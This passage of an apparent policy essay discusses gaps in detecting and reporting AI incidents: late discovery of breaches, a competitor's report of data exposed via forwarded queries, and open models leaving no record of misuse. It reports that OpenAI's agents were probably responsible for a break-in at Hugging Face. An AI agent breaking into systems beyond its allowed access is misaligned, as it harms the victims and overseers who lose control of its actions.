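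Even the large companies struggled to detect these incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's breaches dated back to April. A laboratory with two or three security staff could easily miss something similar, and the state laws do not require a developer that trains only below 10^26 operations to look for incidents or report them.

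In its September report, Anthropic said that the Chinese laboratories had exposed sensitive information, including working passwords for a Russian government database, by forwarding customers' questions to Claude. This was a privacy failure, not a catastrophe, and the account that made it public comes from a competitor. Even so, it shows that serious mistakes can happen at smaller developers without customers hearing about them.

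Open models leave even less of a record. OpenAI can examine what its agents did because they run on computers it controls. DeepSeek can't see what people do with copies of V4-Pro on their own machines, so even if a law required it to report every misuse, it would usually have nothing to report.
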